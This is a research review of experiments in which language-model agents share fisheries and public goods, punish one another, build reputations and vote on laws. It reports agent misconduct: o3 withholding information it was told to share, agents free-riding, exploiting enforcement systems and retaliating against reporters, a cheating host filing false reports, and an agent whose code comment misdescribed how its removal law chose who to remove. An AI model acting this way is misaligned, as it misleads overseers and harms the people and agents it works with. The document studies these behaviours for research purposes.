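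Tewolde and colleagues also let players vote on binding agreements. Contracts that moved points between players raised the gain to 80%, and a mediator that could play for them raised it to 70%. The program carried out both kinds of agreement, so no player had to sacrifice anything to enforce them. The games were also small. The results show that selfish agents can sustain cooperation if they can hold particular partners to account, but they don't show that 64 strangers could.

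### What agents do without instructions

If agents fail only because their users are selfish, agents without selfish instructions should behave well. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game without giving them an explicit goal. In some versions, the choice was also a moral one. For example, the agent ran an AI company and could win three quarters of the market by training its product on data that violated users' privacy, if its rival did not do the same.

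In the neutral versions, cooperation ranged from 0% for Qwen-3-235B to 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The moral stories raised it for every model, to between 7.9% for Qwen and 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o rose from 20% to 68%. In a test with two of the models, rewording the prompts changed the scores by only about 2 percentage points, so the models seem to have responded more to the situation than to particular phrases.

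Cooperation rates are an imperfect measure of morality here, because half of the opponents in these games always defected. An agent that copied its opponent would cooperate only about 50% of the time, and most people wouldn't call it selfish. But the lowest scores are too low to explain this way. Even if Qwen never cooperated with defectors, its average means that it cooperated at most 16% of the time with partners that always cooperated. No user had asked it to exploit them. Like the differences between models in Emergence World, this suggests that the selfishness comes from the agents themselves, though a prompt that casts the agent as the head of a competing company may imply a profit motive.

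### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that had no conflict of interest. Ten agents worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that number. The weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%.

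To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, so a low score suggests they withheld information. When software answered all the requests, a low score suggests the agents were bad at asking or at finishing their tasks. Scores are percentages of the simple program's total.

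| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini mostly couldn't do the task, while o3 was capable of it but its agents didn't share information. In 39% of its private reasoning entries, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such entries. The evidence about o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, so it may have done poorly with automated requests because it couldn't handle so many messages well.

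Selfishness doesn't explain o3's behaviour well, since withholding information earned it nothing. It seems to have treated the exchange as a negotiation although there was nothing to negotiate. Its users weren't to blame either, because the instructions asked for cooperation. When the researchers added a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum. Explicit instructions to send whatever others asked for raised output by 83%. Instructions also had limits in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where agents competed for a fixed amount of computing power and changing their objectives through the prompt didn't bring the group to the best outcome.

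Training a model to give weight to others may not be enough either. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. They gave both ten consulting tasks based on real cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing, then scored the proposals on a seven-point scale against the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams, or 2.3 points higher excluding cases where the model refused the task.

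These teams shared a goal and had no common resource to use up, so the result bears only indirectly on a fishery. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cautions that such studies don't establish that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. But the transcripts suggest one way a group can lose the benefit of its more scrupulous members. When some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them.

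## Do agents monitor and punish one another when they can?

A group can survive a few selfish members if the others notice what they take and punish them for it. Monitoring is easy in most agent societies because the software does it. GovSim's moderator announces every catch, and in the public goods games each agent learns what the others contributed. Punishing is harder because an agent has to give up some of its own resources to do it.

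### What it takes to deter a free-rider

In the sanctioning game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Agents that choose the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens a round, which they can spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gives the recipient 1 token as a reward or takes 3 away as a punishment.

Suppose all seven agents are in the group with sanctions and one of them contributes nothing. It keeps its 20 tokens but gives up its share of what they would have earned in the pot, which is about 4.6. If each of the other six then spends a single token on punishing it, it loses 18:

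$$20 - \frac{1.6 \times 20}{7} \approx 15.4 \;<\; 6 \times 3 = 18.$$

Free-riding is unprofitable if all six other agents punish it, which costs each of them only 1 token. But if one of the six leaves the punishing to the others, the free-rider loses only 15 tokens and comes out 0.4 ahead. If the free-rider starts contributing, each of the other six gains about 4.6 tokens a round, including any who did not help to punish it. Each would therefore prefer to let the others bear the cost, which creates a second-order dilemma. One agent could impose the full punishment alone for 6 tokens, but it would recover the cost only if the free-rider then contributed for at least two rounds.

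The agents can't talk, so they can't arrange to share the work. The program also relabels them every round, so they can't recognise a repeat offender. But an offender can't recognise the agents that punished it either, which removes one reason not to punish.

### Generous models and free-riding ones

The table compares the models with the human participants in Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment, which the game copies. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. Most figures are averages over five runs, but those for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning effort come from one run each.

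| Players | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
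| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four older chat models, which do not reason at length before answering, cooperated well. The Llama agents contributed slightly more than people did. The o1-mini agents gradually reduced their contributions to nothing. One explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff" in a group that cannot punish.

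People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore question whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer pleasant interactions. But Llama's agents had hardly anyone to punish, since none of them free-rode. Because each group ran on one model, the most cooperative agents never met the ones most inclined to free-ride. Putting two o1-mini agents in a group of Llama agents would better test whether Llama punishes.

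The ratio also doesn't show how much agents punished each other. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Without punishment, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. That comes to 51.2 for Llama, whose agents earned 46.8, so they must have spent about 1 token each per round on punishment. At one punishment for every 17 or so rewards, they also gave away nearly all their remaining sanctioning tokens as rewards. If all agents reward each other, the rewards cancel out and no agent has a reason to contribute more.

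By the same calculation, the o3-mini agents at high effort each spent 2 to 3 tokens per round on punishment. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished at all. The human groups that could fine one another but not talk had a similar problem.

### Is reasoning to blame?

The paper's main conclusion is that models trained to reason are worse at cooperating. The evidence is good for o1-mini, which behaved much the same when the researchers changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story. It is weaker for reasoning models in general, because the researchers tested only three, all from OpenAI. One of them, o3-mini, contributed more rather than less at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

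Nobody seems to have repeated this exact game with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from the single-round dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, where newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time, and even it free-rode in about 80% of the public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all models on written reasoning, including the ones that answer immediately. But they told their agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal, so the newer models may have been following instructions.

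### Punishment that lowers contributions

GPT-4o almost never punished in the sanctioning game. But *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) rebuilt a human experiment on whether people trust those who punish, and its GPT-4o agents punished 100% of the time unless the prompt gave them distinct personalities. How often an agent punishes seems to depend heavily on the setting and the prompt. Agents in the sanctioning game could reward one another instead, which may partly explain the difference.

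Agents that do punish don't necessarily get better results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran 12 openly available models through several classic experiments, including a four-player public goods game with the payoffs Fehr and Gächter used with people. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but here it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models the paper could compare, in the worst case by about half of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls.

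Having the option to punish lowered contributions, since the same models contributed more without it. It is less clear whether heavier spending on punishment lowered them further, because falling contributions also give agents more to punish. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. This is weak evidence of restraint, because one of them, Qwen3-8B, contributed everything in every round even when punishment was unavailable, so its agents had nobody to punish.

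In human experiments, people who can't punish usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and then contribute less each round, which leaves room for punishment to raise contributions. Of the 11 models with complete results in Bin Tareaf's game, only one showed this decline. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 finished above 95%. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) also found flat or rising contributions across six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. When a group already contributes nearly everything, punishment can't raise contributions much but can easily lower them.

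Punishment can sustain cooperation among agents. In the public goods game in *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished one another in every run, and final contributions were always higher than in the same game without punishment. After the first punishments, the agents kept contributing without further ones. The best human groups behaved similarly.

In other games, the option to punish made no difference until agents could talk. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 4. None cooperated until they could send messages, and then they cooperated perfectly. In an earlier round of the same study, an agent running on the open model Mixtral decided not to punish because doing so might start "a cycle of retaliation". Players in Janssen's token-collecting game who couldn't chat gave the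 same reason.

Dante's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, rebuilt the 1992 experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner with language model agents and reproduced its central results. This suggests that agents, like people, may need an agreement before they can punish sensibly. However, the models' training data probably included descriptions of the 1992 experiment, so the agents may be repeating a known result.

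Bin Tareaf tested for this kind of imitation in a bargaining game. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers below about a third. He then changed the rules so that the player who refused got 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following the human habit instead of the new payoffs. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason switched from refusing to accepting where the new payoffs justified it. Running Dante's experiment with altered payoffs would show whether his agents were responding to the payoffs or recalling how the game is usually played.

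Agents can also use enforcement against their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that compete for rewards, as marketing agents might compete for attention on social media. Misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage, without being trained or told to. The systems were more robust when they estimated each agent's reliability over time and used escalating penalties for repeated misbehaviour, which resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

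### One greedy outsider

Few of these games include an agent that is set on taking more than its share. In one exception, Piatti and colleagues added a profit-maximising newcomer to an established GovSim group. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, and the original four could respond to the newcomer only by talking to it. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but that is a drop from 8 runs out of 15 to 5, which could easily be chance. The other measures are less ambiguous.

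| Measure | Without newcomer | With newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average total catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Share of the possible catch | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality of catches (100 = equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The average catch nearly halved, although the share of catches above the sustainable limit rose by only about 5 percentage points. A few very large catches seem to have caused much of the harm. Even in one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a lot in its first month before the others persuaded it to cut back.

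A more hostile outsider is harder to persuade. In the fishery in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop paper, a single adversarial agent empties the lake within two to three rounds despite social pressure from the others. Persuasion may work better in GovSim because the outsider there seeks a high income, so the others can appeal to its interest in preserving the fish. An agent that simply takes as much as it can has no such interest.

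The researchers then let the group vote. If a majority agreed, the program immediately returned the offender's catch to the lake. Groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better with this rule across four families of models. Expelling the outsider and returning the catch after a delay were both less effective.

Suppose the lake in GovSim holds 100 tons of fish, the four original agents take 10 tons each, and an outsider takes 50. The remaining 10 tons then double to 20.

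| Response to the outsider | Stock at the start of the next month |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Expel the outsider | 20 |
| Return the catch one month late | 70 |
| Return the catch at once | 100 |

Expelling the outsider prevents another big catch but doesn't replace the fish already taken. With 20 tons left, the other four agents would have to stop fishing for three months to refill the lake. If the outsider had taken 60 tons instead of 50, the lake would be empty and expulsion would achieve nothing. Returning the catch late gives back the fish but not the growth lost in the meantime.

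Restitution also avoids most of the second-order dilemma. Voters give up nothing by voting and all benefit immediately from the returned fish, so nobody gains by leaving enforcement to others. Restitution works even if the outsider never changes its behaviour. If the group punishes an innocent agent by mistake, that agent loses one catch rather than its place in the group. A penalty like this would have helped the AI Village agents who voted out two innocent colleagues.

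But the rule succeeded partly because the simulation allows caught fish to be returned to the lake, and real fishers can't restock a lake with dead fish. It would suit resources that can be handed back intact, such as money or an unused share of computing time. A majority could use the vote to take the catch of a member who had done nothing wrong.

Groups running on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did partly restrain the outsider through conversation alone. If the outsider ran on the same model as the group, this may mean only that Claude outsiders are easier to persuade.

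*MASTOC-LLM*, which Thomas Tuoti published in May 2026, is a simulation built to test whether agents develop monitoring, graduated sanctions and rule changes on their own. Three agents keep cows on a shared pasture. In each round, an agent adds a cow, removes one or does nothing, and may also message the others. In preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek R1, Tuoti identified four ways the commons collapsed, which he calls cooperative paralysis, defection cascade, overshoot-panic and hybrid architecture failure. He reports that the timing of collapse depends on how much the agents remember and whether they can talk.

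He gives no figures, so we can't tell how often each pattern occurred. Apart from complaining, agents in this simulation can hurt an overgrazer only by adding a cow, which hurts the other herder as well. If they never develop graduated sanctions, this may be because they have no way to impose them.

### An offender that does not learn

A sanction can deter an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in their copy of the Emergence World town, where every agent ran on Grok. They first gave the town a signed record of every action but no enforcement, and crime stayed as high as before.

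They then let victims report crimes from anywhere in town and sanctioned the agents they found guilty. With the signed record, 92% of reports led to proof, compared with 42% when the case depended on witnesses. Crime was also lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs. Research on people suggests that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than harsh penalties do, and something similar may have been true of most of the agents.

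The worst offender committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes in each run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, an offender typically committed its next crime within an hour of game time, and offenders went on to target the agents that had reported them. The town charged nothing for reporting a crime, but reporting could make an agent a target, so an agent that wants to avoid trouble in a town like this is better off staying quiet.

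This offender was largely following its prompt, so its behavior is weak evidence of how agents in general respond to penalties. Most of the agents Tewolde and colleagues studied reasoned from self-interest, and such agents should care about losing points.

### Does a bad reputation work as a punishment?

People often respond to a cheat by warning others and finding other partners, which can take far fewer resources than punishing the cheat. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a system that lets agents respond in this way. After each encounter, the program prompts an agent to describe its partner, score it from −1 to 1, and decide whether to deal with it again. The agent can also gossip about the partner to another agent, which then updates its own opinion.

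Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini used the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds when parts of the system were removed.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
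| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Forming an opinion of a partner made a large difference, but gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. One likely reason is that agents rarely warned each other about anyone. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of the gossip was positive. One agent said it wanted to gossip about Isabella, then called her perspective "just remarkable".

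Partner choice may explain why reputation worked in RepuNet but was the weakest of the mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Their agents couldn't choose their partners, so an agent paired with a known cheat could only cooperate and probably lose, or defect and damage its own record. In RepuNet, it could walk away. Cooperative agents formed clusters and left defectors with few partners, so a bad reputation hurt defectors even though no agent gave anything up to punish them.

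An agent that punishes a cheat by defecting also damages its own record, because the next partner sees the defection and may take it for a cheat too. Cooperation fell when Tewolde and colleagues let partners look up whom the agent had defected against, although in theory this information should solve the problem. Their agents used even simple records badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which gives agents no reason to build a good reputation.

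Another difference is that Ren and colleagues made some of their agents prosocial from the start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that this leaves open whether reputation can sustain cooperation among agents that are all self-interested. The prosocial agents can't explain the whole result, since cooperation collapsed in groups that had them but lacked the reputation system. But they may have provided the good partners that made it worthwhile to be selective about whom to interact with.

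Reputation would probably be less effective in a fishery than in trade, where an agent with a bad reputation runs out of customers. Such an agent could still fish unless the others had a way to keep it off the lake.

### Penalties that software carries out

Left to themselves, agents mostly talk, and they reward one another where they have the option. They rate their partners when a program asks them to, and they will sometimes pay to punish if the rules offer it as a move, but they don't seem to think of punishing one another on their own. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules to adopt in three environments, ten times in each. None of the 30 discussions produced a rule that a member should pay to punish another. The penalties the agents wrote about were deductions that an overseer or the simulation itself would make.

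That preference may be sensible, because penalties of this kind have worked well for agents. In the three-player public goods game used by Tewolde and colleagues, each player earns 1.5 points if all three cooperate. If one defects, it earns 2 and the others earn 1 each. If the players sign a contract under which the program moves 0.3 points from a defector to each of the others, a lone defector ends up with 1.4, less than the 1.5 it would earn by cooperating.

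The agents wrote such contracts themselves. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. The models found it harder to write contracts for a trust game, in which one player first decides whether to invest with another. Most models succeeded 50% to 67% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 83% of the time. But a group needs only one good proposal, and once agents had chosen a contract, they nearly always accepted it.

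Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms in their study, including repeated play and reputation with detailed records, can in theory sustain full cooperation. Their proof relies on the threat that if anyone defects, everyone will defect from then on. The large differences between the mechanisms in practice therefore come from how the agents used them. Contracts did best because they left the agents the least to do once the game had started. With repeated play or reputation, the agents have to carry out the threat themselves and expect one another to do so.

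Software can also block an offence before it happens. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues programmed their town to refuse crimes, it refused 341 attempts across 18 runs and none succeeded. This tells us that the software worked, but nothing about whether the agents had learned to respect a rule. (Two of the three researchers designed the underlying protocol, although they registered their plans in advance and published their data.)

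Whoever runs such software also has to be honest. In another experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town and could cheat. The cheating host let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When each organisation checked the shared record for itself, there were no crimes or false convictions in ten runs, even though the host cheated in the same way.

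*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions need institutions that make them legitimate, proportional and reversible. The cheating host's town had no such institutions, and its agents did nothing to create them. They kept filing reports that led to no action. They could have proposed removing an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation, but none did.

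## Can agents make rules for themselves and keep them?

A rule that a group makes for itself can fail because nobody proposes it, the group does not pass it, nobody enforces it, or members break it anyway. For example, two of the three forest communities in Maharashtra failed at enforcement, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues found no enforcement in Emergence World.

The three main experiments on self-rule leave different steps to the agents, and each can reveal failures only at the steps it leaves to them.

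| Experiment | Who proposes | Who decides | Who enforces | Can agents disobey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Every agent, every round | All agents vote | Agents, by punishing one another | Yes |
| Rehm | Any agent that wants to | All agents vote | Software | Hardly |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Candidates for leader | The other agents elect one | Nobody | Yes |

### A norm chosen by vote

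In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, ten agents share a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each round, every agent chooses a fishing effort from 0 to 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock. Each agent also has to eat a fixed amount, and it dies if its total falls below zero. A run ends when the lake collapses, when the first agent dies, or after 50 rounds.

Unlike GovSim's agents, these agents don't know how fast the fish grow back. They see one another's effort and total payoff and have to infer the rest. If $R$ fish remain after the catch, the next round starts with

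$$R + rR\left(1 - \frac{R}{300}\right).$$

Growth is fastest at 150 fish, when the lake gains $75r$ fish a round. That is 15 fish (1.5 per agent) on the harsh lake ($r = 0.2$) and 45 fish (4.5 per agent) on the rich lake ($r = 0.6$). Both lakes are much less forgiving than GovSim, where agents can sustainably catch half the fish in a full lake every month.

After fishing, each agent may punish another, and then the group votes on a norm for the next round. Gupta and colleagues describe the punishment as costly, and the prompt tells agents they will have to pay for it. But the paper's list of parameters sets the punisher's cost at 0 and the target's loss at 10. If the runs with language models used those values, punishing was free, so there was no second-order dilemma, and the results are weak evidence of whether agents will pay to enforce a norm.

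To find out what sustained the groups, the researchers removed the vote, the information about how well other agents were doing, or both. The table averages over three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B), both lakes, and groups that began selfish, altruistic or mixed.

| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Voting and imitation | about 23 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
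| Neither | 16.2 |

The paper doesn't give the figure for voting and imitation together. You can calculate it from the overall average of 21.0 rounds if that average gives all four versions equal weight, as the reported sample sizes imply.

Voting on a norm added about 11 rounds. Imitation alone added about one, which could easily be chance, and combining it with voting seems to have reduced the gain from voting by about four rounds.

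Imitation can undo a norm because agents that break it earn more in the short run. In any given round, an agent fishing at full effort catches two thirds more than one fishing at 0.6, while the damage comes later and falls on all ten. For some time, then, the richest agents are those that have overfished the most, and an agent looking for a successful neighbour to copy will pick one of them. Defection spread the same way among the simulated users in Willis's study, who copied whoever earned more. A norm chosen by vote gives everyone the same target no matter who is ahead. Imitation did better in some groups that started out altruistic, perhaps because the successful agents there were also fishing sustainably.

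With voting only, groups that started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds, while the altruistic and mixed groups averaged about 21.5. An agent's starting disposition was a single line in its prompt, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do", and the agent could rewrite it every round. On the rich lake, some altruistic groups fished so little that a member starved, which ended the run. Groups that start greedy and then vote to cut back avoid this, which may explain part of the difference.

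### Models, dispositions and luck

Gupta and colleagues also ran the full version, with voting and imitation, on seven models. On the harsh lake, groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting disposition, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o agents lasted longer when they started out altruistic. On the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. The table shows how much of the variation in survival time each factor accounts for.

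| Source of variation | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting disposition | 2% | 2% |
| Particular pairings of model and disposition | 11% | 4% |
| Differences between runs with the same set-up | about 80% | about 65% |

The model mattered more than its starting values, especially in lakes where it had time to adapt. But most of the variation was between runs with the same model, lake and starting values. This is a good reason to be careful with studies like Emergence World, which reports one run per town.

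The norms help explain the difference between models. On the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both began by proposing that everybody fish at full effort, and both claimed that this would keep the lake healthy. DeepSeek-R1's agents had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o's agents cut it to 0.9 and then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only by round 30. These groups passed a rule every round, because the program prompted them for proposals and one always won, but they struggled to propose the right rule soon enough.

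By round 40, DeepSeek-R1's agents were also proposing that villagers pay part of their earnings into a common pool to keep the poorest alive, but the simulation had no way for them to do this. Gupta and colleagues measured how closely each agent's stated norm matched the group's, but not how closely its fishing followed the group's norm, so it is hard to say how often agents ignored a norm they had voted for.

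### Laws written as code

In Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, it is much harder for agents to ignore a law because software carries it out. Five agents fish and then discuss the state of the lake. Each may then write a law as a short Python program that can change catch limits, savings, a shared treasury, the penalty for exceeding a limit, or who belongs to the group.

The simulation first tests each proposed law in a sandbox copy of the world. It rejects a law that creates resources out of nothing or sets an agent's catch limit too low to live on, and the law's author gets two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs every round until the group repeals it. Unless a law changes the penalty, an agent that exceeds its limit loses everything it caught above the limit.

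The table shows the share of 40 runs in each condition that reached the twelfth round without anyone starving. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, so the group needs 35.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-rule seems to help when there is enough fish for everyone. In 15 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, only one of the two groups avoided starvation, and in 12 of those it was the group with laws. That gives $p = 0.035$, but the result is not significant after correction ($p = 0.211$).

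Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most. None of its groups lasted the year without laws, but four out of five did with them. This suggests that Haiku's agents could see the need for a limit but didn't keep to one on their own. Mistral Large 3 had no successes either way, since a limit on catches doesn't help agents that starve from catching too little. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one.

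### The laws that voters reject

The smallest lake can feed four agents but not five, so the group has to find food elsewhere, remove somebody, or let somebody starve. Agents readily thought of removing somebody but rarely voted for it. The table covers all 2,171 valid proposals on the three lakes.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare, such as taxes and transfers | 29.5% | 23.4% |
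| Removal at once, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal later, under some condition | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% |

Self-rule in this experiment therefore failed mostly because the agents voted bills down. Many of the bills were bad, though, so the voters were not to blame for every rejection. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 bills that named agents to remove would have removed two or more, and only one of those 91 passed. The agents due for removal voted yes 6% of the time, and the agents who would have stayed voted yes only 18% of the time.

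The one that passed, written by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, removed four of the five members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Forty groups voted on laws on the smallest lake with an empty treasury and no extended reasoning. This group was the only one of them to get through the year without starvation, and it finished with one member. Rehm counts removal separately from starvation, so the group is a success by his measure.

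Almost all removal bills (98%) set a criterion instead of naming agents, and the sandbox then determined which agents met it. On the smallest lake, agents without extended reasoning voted for their own bill 66% of the time when it would remove only others, but 19% of the time when it would remove them too.

### The same removal, now or later

Bills that postponed a removal passed more often, but that may be because they were better bills. To check, Rehm took a law that one group had passed. It sets emergency catch limits when the stock is low and removes any agent whose catch and savings are too small to live on. He varied the stock level that triggers the law and collected about 2,400 votes on the versions from all eight models.

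A law that would immediately remove an agent named on the ballot received 8% of votes in favour, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only once the stock had fallen to 10 tons. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted against the immediate version and for the postponed version in all 60 votes on each. A matching law that protected the same agent received 60% support if it took effect immediately and 63% if it took effect later, so postponement removed most of the objection to the removal.

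These two versions differ in both timing and naming. A follow-up experiment varied them separately.

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 9% | 15% |
| Removal later | 33% | 55% |

Timing mattered more than naming the agent to be removed, which mainly affected that agent's own vote. Naming cut voters' support for their own postponed removal from 54% to 15%, but their support for another agent's only from 56% to 51%.

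The voters had noticed the removal clause. The ballot summary mentioned it, and two thirds of the voters mentioned it when explaining their votes on the postponed version. When the full code replaced the summary, support for the two versions fell to 4% and 35%, but the large gap between them remained.

Agents could sensibly prefer the postponed version, since a penalty for an emergency may never apply. But a removal at 10 tons would come too late to save anyone. Even if the law left only one agent in the game, that agent would take the 7 tons it needed, the remaining 3 would double to 6, and it would starve the next round unless it had savings.

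The simulated groups show a similar pattern. All seven groups that first removed a member within three rounds avoided starvation, but only one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later did. The samples are small, and the early groups may have been in better shape to begin with. Still, voters seem to have been most willing to approve the removals that were least likely to help.

### How the question is put

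Rehm also tested how much the wording of the prompt affects these votes. He used the same simple law each time, which removes a single named agent, and added different notes to the prompt. The models cast 5,760 votes in all.

On the smallest lake, 34% of agents accepted their own removal when the prompt had no note. That share rose to 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling agents to put their own survival first. The note praising sacrifice also endorses removal and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game", so 91% is best read as an upper limit on what wording can achieve. Still, the difference of nearly 90 percentage points between the two notes makes it unlikely that the agents have a fixed attitude to self-sacrifice.

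Another note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The bill met none of those conditions, and the note lowered support for removing somebody else by 28 points. Telling voters that the removed agent would die lowered support by only 10 points, so a procedural rule that somebody had given them restrained the agents more than the harm did. They reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they saw, so the notes changed how they voted without much changing how often they saw an ethical problem.

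### A treasury, more reasoning and a single ruler

If the vote is the obstacle, a group could do better if it reasoned more before voting, dropped the vote, or had enough savings that nobody needed to go. Rehm tested all three on the smallest lake, again with 40 runs each.

| Version | Runs without starvation | Average members at the end | Laws passed per run | Removal bills passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
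| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 | 3.7 | 5 of 147 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 10.6 | 47 of 156 |
| Single ruler | 15.0% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 32 of 32 |
| Treasury of 100 tons | 27.5% | 1.40 | 5.0 | 5 of 49 |

Groups with extended reasoning and groups with the treasury succeeded at the same rate. However, all 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with the treasury still had all five members.

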